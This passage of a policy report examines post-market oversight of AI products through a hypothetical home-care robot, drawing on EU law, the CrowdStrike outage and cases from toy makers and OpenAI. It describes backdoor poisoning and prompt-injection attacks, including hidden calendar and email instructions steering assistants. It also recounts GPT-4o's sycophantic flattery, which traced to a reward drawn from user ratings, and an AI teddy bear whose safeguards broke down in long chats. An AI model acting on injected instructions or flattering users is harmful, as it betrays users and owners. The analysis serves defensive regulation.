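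A larger study supports this. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found nothing about 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study, so the absence of reports was a poor guide to whether a device had a problem. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports that used a different name.

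*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may have caused less harm. But many of them only advise doctors, and when a doctor follows bad advice, people may blame the doctor instead of the device, or not report the harm at all.

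Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, and on its performance. These reports would show the FDA trends as well as individual incidents, if manufacturers measure performance in the first place. Regulators would also need to know how much people use each product. Stein and Dunlop note that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies, but that governments have no comparable power to obtain figures on the use of AI. For the home-care robot, the weekly hours of operation and number of fall alerts for each software version would be enough to judge incident reports against use, and would reveal almost nothing about any one household.

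## Tracking changes in security, privacy and resilience

The home-care robot can become less secure, more intrusive and more fragile while its rate of missed falls stays the same. Suppose it misses 5% of falls in both January and June, but in between, a researcher publishes a flaw in its camera software, the manufacturer starts training its speech model on recordings from people's bedrooms, and the company moves its backup servers into the same data centre as its main ones.

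The manufacturer therefore needs other signals.

| Property | What can change while the miss rate stays at 5% | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Somebody discovers a flaw in a component | Comparing the robot's component list with newly published vulnerabilities |
| Privacy | The manufacturer collects more data, draws new conclusions from it or keeps it for training | Comparing the data, purposes and recipients before and after each update |
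| Resilience | More functions come to depend on one server, supplier or update channel | Disconnecting the robot in a test and timing its recovery |

These signals can also change faster than a miss rate, which builds up over hundreds of falls. For example, one published flaw can make ten thousand robots insecure in an afternoon.

### Flaws that come to light after sale

A product that hasn't changed in years can become easier to attack when someone publishes a flaw in it, because attackers everywhere can then look for products with that flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed such a flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to keep records. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a short piece of text. Many companies spent weeks finding out whether they used Log4j, because it was often inside components they had bought.

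The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation) will require manufacturers to keep a machine-readable list of each product's components, known as a software bill of materials. They must also test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide the fixes free. Where technically feasible, they must release security fixes separately from new functions, so that an owner can fix a flaw in a robot's camera without also accepting a new voice.

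The component list only has to cover the "top-level dependencies", roughly the components that the manufacturer added directly. Log4j was often included indirectly, through other components, so a manufacturer whose list met only the legal minimum might still have had to search for it.

Manufacturers have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. If people typically keep a home-care robot for eight years, a five-year support period is too short. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. After that date, the robot's known security flaws may accumulate even if it still detects falls as well as before. The Act's preamble suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code then so that others can maintain the product, but the Act doesn't require this.

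The rules are looser for software sold in successive versions. If the later versions are substantial modifications, the company may fix security flaws in only the latest one, as long as users of older versions can switch to it free of charge and without buying new equipment. A robot's owner might therefore have to accept a redesigned companion app to get a security fix.

### Reporting since September 2026

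Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event since 11 September 2026, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, which is a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used. The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an intruder planting malicious code in the channel that delivers updates. Manufacturers file a single report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report normally goes to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, and the team passes it on to other countries where the product is on sale.

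Suppose the manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that intruders have been watching people through the robot's camera. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. Tuesday. By 9 a.m. Thursday, it must describe the flaw and what the company and its customers can do about it. If a fix is ready the following Monday, the final report is due 14 days later. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the second notification.

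The 14 days start only once a fix or workaround is available. A manufacturer that cannot produce one has no deadline for its final report, though the national team can ask for interim reports. Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that researchers find and disclose in good faith, so the authorities may learn of a flaw only after someone has exploited it. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform will accept voluntary reports of such flaws, and of near misses, in a later phase.

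The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, summarising the Commission's draft guidance, notes that the rest of the Act applies to these products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. The maker of a robot sold in 2024 must therefore warn the authorities within 24 hours if intruders are using the robot's camera. The Act does not require the maker to repair the camera, although other laws may.

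There is little evidence yet on how well reporting works. The day before the duty began, Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reported in a press release that only three in ten companies were prepared (*Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). By 1 December, the German government considered the reporting process to be running but saw problems with testing bodies and capacity (heise online, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A German bill would make the Federal Office for Information Security the supervisor, with 141 posts for the work, but two deadlines had already passed by the beginning of November (Seyfferth, *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*, 2026).

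The shortage of testing bodies could delay assessments in 2027. The Act classes home voice assistants and security cameras as "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessor unless they fully apply recognised standards. The robot might well fall into this class.

Manufacturers might not report everything they should, even if the platform works. To check, outsiders would need to know how many reports were filed, how quickly they arrived and how soon fixes followed. ENISA must publish a report on trends every two years. The first is due by September 2028, within 24 months of the start of reporting.

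### Keeping a security certificate after a change

Lund objected that cybersecurity certificates describe a product only as it was on the day of the assessment. Certification bodies deal with what happens afterwards through a procedure called assurance continuity, which comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The EU's 2024 certification scheme includes a version of this procedure.

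When a manufacturer changes a certified product, it writes an analysis of how the change affects security, and the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change doesn't affect the confidence established by the original evaluation, so the body can update the certificate based on the analysis. After a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the affected parts again, though it can reuse earlier results for the rest. The amount of code altered doesn't determine whether a change is major, so a one-line change to the password check could be major even though a new set of screen colours that touches hundreds of files may be minor.

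The EU scheme also allows a manufacturer to have its process for issuing patches certified together with the product. It can then release certain patches first and deal with the paperwork within five working days:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the certified part of the product, the manufacturer reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If the patch is a minor change that the manufacturer described in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate.
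- If the patch repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the laboratory re-evaluates the product while customers are already installing the patch.

Under this scheme, the manufacturer lists some changes in advance and the assessor approves the manufacturer's process for handling the others. This combines two approaches that medical and vehicle regulators developed separately. The scheme also applies when someone discovers a new vulnerability in a certified product that has not changed. The manufacturer must then analyse the vulnerability's impact, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

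The scheme is voluntary for most products, and companies have mainly used Common Criteria certificates for things like smartcards and security chips. A chip keeps a narrow function for years, so an assessor can tell fairly exactly what a change affects. This would be much harder with a retrained speech model.

### Attacks that work through the model

An ordinary software flaw is in particular lines of code, which an engineer can usually correct once they are found. Attackers can also exploit AI systems in ways that don't depend on faulty code.

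An attacker can poison the training data by slipping in examples that teach the model to misbehave when a certain signal appears. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. A poisoned fall detector could pass every accuracy test, because the test recordings would not contain the signal. The manufacturer has a better chance of catching the problem if it records where its training data came from and who could alter it. The Act's component list doesn't clearly require these records, since it covers software rather than training examples.

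Another attack is to hide instructions in the material a model reads. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can confuse the two. In August 2025, researchers showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant switch appliances on and off in a smart home. Google had added defences by then. The robot would face the same kind of attack if its owner asked it to read her email aloud and one of the messages contained an instruction to unlock the front door.

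In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this weakness might never be completely fixed. That is hard to reconcile with a law that requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can still make a successful attack harmless. If the door opens only when the owner enters a code, and the language model has no access to the lock, the contents of the email don't matter much.

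The manufacturer has less control over a rented model. Software that users only access remotely is not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the account of the Commission's final guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act does cover remote processing if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The Act would therefore cover a fall detector that runs on the manufacturer's own servers, but probably not another company's general-purpose language model. If attackers found a new way to manipulate that model, its developer might have no duty under the Act to tell the robot's manufacturer.

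### When an update changes the use of data

In 2014, the American television maker Vizio began recording what people watched, second by second. It built the tracking software into new televisions and installed it remotely on sets it had already sold, according to a 2017 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of New Jersey. Owners of the older sets saw a short notice that the privacy policy had changed, but the notice didn't mention viewing data. Vizio sold the viewing histories along with details such as viewers' age and income. It settled for $2.2 million and agreed to delete older data and ask for consent in future.

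The pictures on those televisions were as sharp after the update as before, so anyone monitoring only how well the product worked would have found nothing wrong.

A company can also change where it processes data the product already handles. Some of Amazon's Echo speakers used to offer American customers a setting that turned their speech into text on the device, so the recording never left the house. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025, when it was introducing a version of its Alexa assistant based on generative AI, and from then on sent every request to its servers as audio. Customers could still tell Amazon not to keep the recordings, but they lost the option not to send them, which may have been why they bought that model.

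New inferences are harder to spot because the product collects the same data as before. The robot's camera already films its owner walking, and after an update the robot could use the same footage to estimate whether she shows early signs of dementia. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts count as sensitive data, so the estimate would probably need the stricter legal basis that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for health data.

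Training on customers' data can be just as invisible. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. In summary proceedings, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and noted that users could object or make their posts private. The ruling would give little support to a robot manufacturer that trained on recordings from customers' homes, because people choose to publish posts, whereas a recording of someone calling for help from the bathroom floor is private and reveals something about her health.

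Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation needs a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. The robot would almost certainly need an assessment because it combines new technology, health data, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people. Article 35(11) then requires a review where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. Moving video from the robot to a server, adding the dementia estimate and using recordings for training all change the risk. Switching to a smaller model that does the same job on the same data probably doesn't change it.

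These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A company does not become a controller just by making the product. If all the footage stays on the robot, the manufacturer may never process any personal data. An update that sends footage to the manufacturer's servers could then make the company subject to the GDPR's main duties for the first time, and it would have no earlier assessment to review.

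The controller decides whether the risk has changed, much as a carmaker decides whether an update affects an approved function. The controller must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. Otherwise, the authority may never see the assessment unless it asks for it.

Outsiders can check some of this. A researcher who connects the robot to a monitored network can see where it sends data and how much, even if she cannot read the contents. If uploads rise from 5 megabytes a day to 2 gigabytes after an update, the robot has probably started sending video. But the dementia estimate and the training could both use footage already on the server, without changing the traffic. An inspector could find those changes only in the company's records, so a register of purposes is as important as a register of software versions.

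### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of an attack and runs deep inside the operating system. On 19 July 2024, it sent Falcon's Windows users a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. The file made Falcon compare 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

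Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the twenty-first position. CrowdStrike's automatic checker also had a fault and passed the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were used by airlines, hospitals and banks. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a repair, so technicians had to delete the file from each one by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

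The robot's manufacturer can repair ten thousand robots overnight with an update, but only if they still switch on. If an update stops them from starting, they cannot receive the next one.

Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older, better-tested version of Falcon, but this didn't protect them because the choice applied only to the program. CrowdStrike classed the files describing suspicious behaviour as content and sent them to everyone at once. After the failure, it began to release these files in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. AI products also depend on material that a company might class as content, such as a model's standing instructions, lists of blocked words and the documents it can retrieve. A regulator that requires careful release of "software" should make sure that the term covers anything that can stop the product working.

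### Dependence on remote services

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's services failed for many users for much of the day. The outage affected ChatGPT and the models that other companies build into their products. OpenAI traced it to a routine operating-system update that had cut many of its servers off from the network. Products that relied on the models got no answer, although the models had not become less accurate.

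Four months later, a fault in Amazon's cloud service showed how far a shared supplier's problems can spread. Two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the network address of a database in Virginia that many other services relied on. Alexa stopped responding, and some owners of internet-connected beds made by Eight Sleep could not change the temperature or lower the raised end. Eight Sleep soon added a mode that lets a phone control the bed directly over Bluetooth.

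Each outside service a product depends on can add to the time it is unavailable. Suppose the robot's speech function needs the household's broadband (available 99.5% of the time), the manufacturer's servers (99.9%) and a rented language model (99.5%). If the three fail independently, speech works 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 98.9% of the time and is unavailable for about 96 hours a year. Adding a second, equally reliable language model as a backup reduces this to about 53 hours, of which the broadband accounts for about 44 and the manufacturer's servers for most of the rest. But if both language models run in the same data centre, they may fail together, and the backup would then reduce downtime by less.

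A supplier may also go out of business. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round had collapsed. It made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800 and relied on language models in the cloud. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home. If closing down leaves a manufacturer unable to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the Act will require it to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand, but will not require the product to keep working.

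### What a regulator could require

Staged release would have limited the CrowdStrike failure. If 1% of the affected computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works less well for rare faults. Suppose the robot's manufacturer sends an update to 100 robots and waits a day. If the update stops one robot in 50 from starting, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 will fail. If it stops one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, and the manufacturer would need to update about 3,000 robots in the first stage to raise it to 95%. The first group should also resemble the rest, because the manufacturer would learn little about old robots with weak batteries by updating 100 new ones in its town.

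A fallback is a simpler version of a function that works when the normal one does not. The robot could carry a small fall detector that needs no server, and call for help over the mobile network when the broadband is down. To test this, an assessor could disconnect the robot from the broadband for a day, play it recordings of falls, and count how many calls it makes. The test needs repeating after every major update, because engineers who improve the main detector may forget that the small one depends on the same camera software.

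Recovery needs its own test. A regulator could set a target, such as restoring fall detection in 99% of homes within four hours, and ask the manufacturer to rehearse a complete server failure once a year. The test has to simulate the whole fleet, because ten thousand robots reconnecting in the same minute can overload a server that has just restarted.

EU product law partly covers resilience. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions, including after an incident, and to limit the disruption they cause to other devices and services, but it sets no recovery time. The AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways a high-risk system may achieve robustness.

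Financial regulators ask for more. Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers have had to set recovery targets, test their continuity plans every year and keep a register of their technology suppliers. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities collect component lists to study the EU's dependence on particular software. Such a study would have helped with the Log4j vulnerability, but it would not show how many care robots depend on the same rented language model, because component lists don't have to include remote services.

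### Urgent security fixes and safety tests

Suppose attackers are using a flaw that lets them move a robot's arm. The manufacturer has a patch, but full safety tests of the patch take three weeks. The attacks will continue if the manufacturer waits, but releasing the patch before the tests finish might make the arm slower to stop when someone is in the way.

Several existing rules favour fast security fixes. The EU certification scheme lets customers install a critical patch while the laboratory evaluates it. The FDA generally requires no new application for a change that only strengthens a medical device's cybersecurity, although the manufacturer must still check that nothing else has changed. The Cyber Resilience Act requires fixes "without delay". *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, a Center for Cybersecurity Policy publication from an industry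 coalition, says the Commission's July 2026 guidance makes a routine fix less likely to trigger heavy compliance work.

In *AI Is Getting Physical — and the Law Can’t Keep Up*, Becher (2025) quotes Neil Sahota, an adviser to the UN on AI, who proposes that accountability for AI devices in the United States cover a device's whole life. Under such a system, updates after sale would count as new product releases, and authorities would recertify devices continuously. Without an exception for urgent fixes, known security holes would stay open for longer.

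None of these rules specifies how much safety testing is enough in an emergency, so the answer depends largely on the robot's design. If a separate, locked component limits the arm's force, engineers can show within hours that the patch does not change it, and test the rest later. The manufacturer could also switch off remote control of the arm while the tests run. The owner would lose that function for three weeks, but the fall detector would keep working.

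Rollback is less useful for a security patch than for a bad model. If the patch makes the arm unsafe, returning to the previous version brings back the security flaw, which attackers may by then have found by studying the patch. A manufacturer that issues an urgent fix needs another fallback, such as a safe mode in which the robot can detect falls and make calls but not move.

### Detailed logs and privacy

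An investigator wants to know what a robot sensed, what it decided and which software it was running. Sahota proposes a "black box recorder" for each AI device, a secure log that anyone could review at any time. Letting anyone review the log from a bedroom camera would give far too many people access.

The Cyber Resilience Act limits the data a product may process to what its intended purpose requires. It also requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as access or changes to data, but lets users opt out. An owner who opts out to protect her privacy loses the log that would have shown a break-in. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, with no such opt-out, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. A robot that falls under both laws may need two logs with different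 rules.

EU vehicle law handles a simpler problem more neatly. New cars carry a recorder that keeps data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The law requires the data to be anonymous and the recorder to work as a closed system, so the data cannot become a general record of where people drive.

If the robot saved half a minute of video only when it detected a fall, it would have no video of the falls it missed, which are the ones an investigator most needs to see. A better design might keep the last 24 hours of video on the robot, encrypted and constantly overwritten, and let the owner or her daughter save it if something has gone wrong. Records of software versions, commands and alerts reveal much less about the owner, so the manufacturer could keep those for years.

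### Automatic updates and resilience

Most people don't install updates promptly, so automatic installation is the best protection against known flaws, but it also allows one bad update to reach every product at once. The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where appropriate, above all in consumer products, and lets users postpone them or switch them off. This requirement does not apply where users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, particularly in critical and industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. Manufacturers must still make fixes for these products available without delay.

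The home-care robot fits both descriptions. Automatic updates are clearly better for a woman who lives alone and never opens the settings menu. A town that runs 400 robots as a care service would want to try an update on ten of them first, and it has the staff to do so. The manufacturer could offer both arrangements for the same machine, but the town would then have to install the fixes it had postponed. If it forgets, its robots will be less secure than those that update automatically.

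The Act doesn't mention staged release, but it requires installation within an "appropriate timeframe", which leaves room for it. Sending a fix to a tenth of the robots each day for ten days would leave the average robot exposed for four and a half days longer than sending it to all of them on the first day. This delay is reasonable if nobody is exploiting the flaw. If attackers already have access to people's cameras, the manufacturer might test the fix on 100 robots for an hour and then release it to all the others, accepting that the test will miss a rare fault.

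## Audits, incident reports and withdrawal from the market

Suppose an update makes the home-care robot's fall detector unreliable in dim light. A woman falls in her hallway one evening and lies there until morning because the robot doesn't phone her daughter. She ends up in hospital with kidney damage from the long wait. Several people, most of whom know only part of what happened, have to act before anyone corrects the fault in the other robots.

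| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or alarm | The daughter, a nurse, or the manufacturer's own monitoring | The daughter assumes the robot was switched off; the nurse never hears about the robot |
| Incident report | The manufacturer, or a care service that uses the robots | Customer support treats the call as a one-off |
| Investigation | The manufacturer, then an authority | The robot has since installed another update and overwritten its log |
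| Order | The authority | The order misses the same robot sold under another brand |
| Fix or rollback | The manufacturer | Robots that are offline don't receive it |
| Check that it worked | The manufacturer, ideally with someone independent | The tests use the same well-lit recordings as before |

The last step is easy to skip because the company has usually announced the repair by then. Waymo had updated its driverless fleet by the end of June 2026, but its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again by October.

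### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a malfunction is a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters here because the robot did not cause the woman's fall. If she broke her wrist in the fall, the detector did not contribute to that injury. But her kidney damage came from the hours she spent on the floor, which a working detector would have prevented.

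Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed to it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has 7 days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

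These deadlines start only when someone learns of the incident. A care service that uses the robots must report a serious incident to the manufacturer and the authorities, but a person who uses one in their own home has no such duty, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

The reporting route also depends on whether the manufacturer sells the robot as a medical device or as a machine. If it is a medical device, injuries fall under the reporting rules in medical device law, and the AI Act requires additional reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. If it is a machine, Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply directly.

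Even complete reporting would reveal a gradual decline in performance very slowly. Suppose ten thousand robots are present at a total of 100 falls a week, and one missed fall in 50 leads to serious harm. If the detector misses 5% of falls, the authority can expect one or two reports in three months. If the miss rate doubles, it can expect two or three, which is too small an increase to show that anything has changed.

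### Powers to demand access, restriction or recall

An authority that investigates a high-risk system can demand its documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge compliance.

If the system does not comply, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall applies to products that customers already have. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, so a manufacturer could carry one out remotely. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the product in its own country. It must then inform the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. The authority can also demand measures against a system that complies with every requirement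 but still poses a risk.

| Rules | What they cover | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports and recalls under the General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products | 13 December 2024 |
| Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission powers to evaluate a model and request its restriction, withdrawal or recall | General-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
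| Incident reports, access and corrective powers for high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same | Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The articles on incidents and corrective powers formally took effect in August 2026, but they will matter little in practice until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

### The general rules for consumer products

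The General Product Safety Regulation already applies to household products that no AI rule covers. It requires companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety, and its preamble mentions the risks that connected products pose to children's mental health. Its provisions on accidents and recalls also apply to consumer goods that have their own sector laws, such as toys.

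A manufacturer that learns of an accident involving death or serious effects on health must report it "without undue delay" through an online portal. The Regulation sets no deadline in days and, unlike the AI Act, has no categories for fundamental rights and the environment. Both laws require a company that discovers a danger to tell the authorities even if no one has been hurt yet.

The consumer rules are more detailed about how companies must treat customers. In a recall, the company must contact every buyer it can identify, and the notice may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The company must normally let customers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The Regulation allows a single remedy when offering others would be disproportionate, and a manufacturer that can repair a robot overnight with an update might argue this about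 refunds. Online marketplaces must remove a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order.

American authorities have weaker recall powers. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) points out that virtually all recalls in the United States are voluntary, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot simply order one.

### ChatGPT's agreeable update

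On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had done well in nearly all of OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

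That trial was poorly suited to catching this fault, because OpenAI had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training and looked at the same kind of ratings in the trial. A model that has learned to please people will get good ratings from them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking when considered alone, had together weakened the reward signal that limited flattery.

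Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test scores and happy users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored usage and feedback while users posted examples of the model's absurd praise online, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the praise. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

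OpenAI removed the fault faster than any authority could have. If the AI Act's 15-day limit for reporting had applied, the report would have been due ten days after the fault was gone. But OpenAI had two advantages that many manufacturers lack. It ran every copy of the model on servers it controlled, and the fault was so obvious that people noticed it within hours and found it funny enough to share. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at advising people with depression, users might not have noticed anything to share.

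OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It has since voluntarily committed to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce even small updates.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 it ran on GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model. Murray and colleagues, working for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, bought it along with three other AI toys. They could not fully test one of the four because it could not hold an internet connection.

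Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they raised a sexual topic, it discussed it in graphic detail and introduced other sexual topics, in conversations that lasted up to an hour, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). Its safeguards worked at first but broke down as the conversation went on.

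The group published its findings on Thursday 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy's access to its models for policy violations (Futurism, *Not Playing Around*). FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company was conducting an internal safety audit (CP24, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, 2025).

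By 27 November, two weeks after the report, Kumma was on sale again at the same price. FoloToy's website now listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In a statement, FoloToy said it had sent out stronger content moderation and new safety rules through its cloud system. Unlike a sales pause alone, such an update can reach bears already in children's bedrooms. The statement included no test results and did not mention refunds. Because the toy's conversation depends on its language model, a new model needs new tests, and two weeks is a short time to do them.

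The repair seems to have worked, though. When the consumer group tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). This is good evidence because the same organisation looked for the same fault a year later, but it isn't proof, since these toys can answer the same question differently each time.

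Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argues that no ban was needed in this case, because testers found the problem and publicity forced a repair within weeks. He adds that a ban removes a reason to invest in safety by treating careful and careless companies alike, and that it stops researchers from learning how children use the toys over a year of ordinary life.

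Another toy from the same tests weakens this argument. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers in 2025. That December, the company announced a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny gave explicit answers again and told testers where to find bleach and knives. Publicity worked on FoloToy but not on Alilo, possibly because FoloToy had also lost its model supplier and had to change something before it could sell a working bear.

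American public authorities played little visible part in this. US senators expressed concern about AI toys in a letter that Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published in December. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests show they are safe. The groups had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many promoted for three-year-olds but with age settings of 16 to 18. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the tested toys.

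California has chosen the approach Hinduja opposed. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that a new law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027. The bill Hinduja criticised in August would have lasted until 2031. A pause on sales does not affect toys that families already own, so somebody still has to keep testing those.

### The UN arrangement and its audits

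A charity found Kumma's fault by buying one and talking to it for an hour. An authority could routinely buy and test products in the same way, without waiting for a complaint, and UNECE recommended something similar in October 2024.

The recommendation is part of a "common regulatory arrangement", a set of shared principles that countries can use when they write product rules. It covers products with AI or other software that can be upgraded after sale, except autonomous road vehicles and weapons. Heidi Lund, who wrote the 2023 Swedish report, chaired the working party that developed it, and several of its ideas resemble hers.

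The United Nations' *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) starts from the premise that "zero risk is not achievable". It recommends that regulators decide how much risk is tolerable and make sure someone discloses the remaining risk. Before sale, a low-risk product might need no checks, a medium-risk one a declaration by the supplier, and a high-risk one an independent assessment. For testing, the document recommends listing the situations a product could face, working out which hazards could occur in each, and testing the most probable and most dangerous ones.

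After sale, the arrangement calls for four things:

- Authorities build checks for continuous compliance into their normal work.
- Independent auditors regularly examine products already on the market. The audits are mandatory, and each criterion has only two results, compliant or non-compliant.
- Companies promptly call back products that no longer comply and take them off the market.
- If the failure is critical, an international alert warns other countries.

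"Mandatory" here describes what a national law should require of companies, but the arrangement itself is voluntary for governments. A government agency adopts it by signing a declaration, in which it also pledges to propose examples for particular products and share what it learns. When UNECE launched the declaration, it called the method "non-binding" and invited governments to join projects on medical devices, electrical appliances or toys. Neither the declaration nor the launch announcement lists an agency that has signed, so it is unclear whether any has adopted the arrangement.

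A pass-or-fail audit suits some properties well. American law allows at most 100 parts per million of lead in a children's toy. A laboratory can measure this, the result will be the same next week, and the manufacturer knows exactly what limit to meet. A pass-or-fail audit can similarly check the robot's force limit and whether its software matches the version in the manufacturer's register.

A simple pass-or-fail verdict does not suit a conversation well. A ten-minute audit would probably have passed the AI teddy bear Kumma in 2025, because its safeguards failed later in the conversation. The arrangement itself acknowledges that AI systems can behave differently in similar conditions, and that no standard can describe their functions well enough for compliance to guarantee safety, which is hard to reconcile with a simple verdict.

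Measured performance also varies by chance. Suppose the fall detector must catch 90% of falls, and the auditor plays it 200 recordings. A detector that really catches 91% will fail about one audit in four, while one that catches 88% will pass slightly more than one in five. The auditor can reduce both errors by using more recordings, but chance will always affect the result for a product close to the limit.

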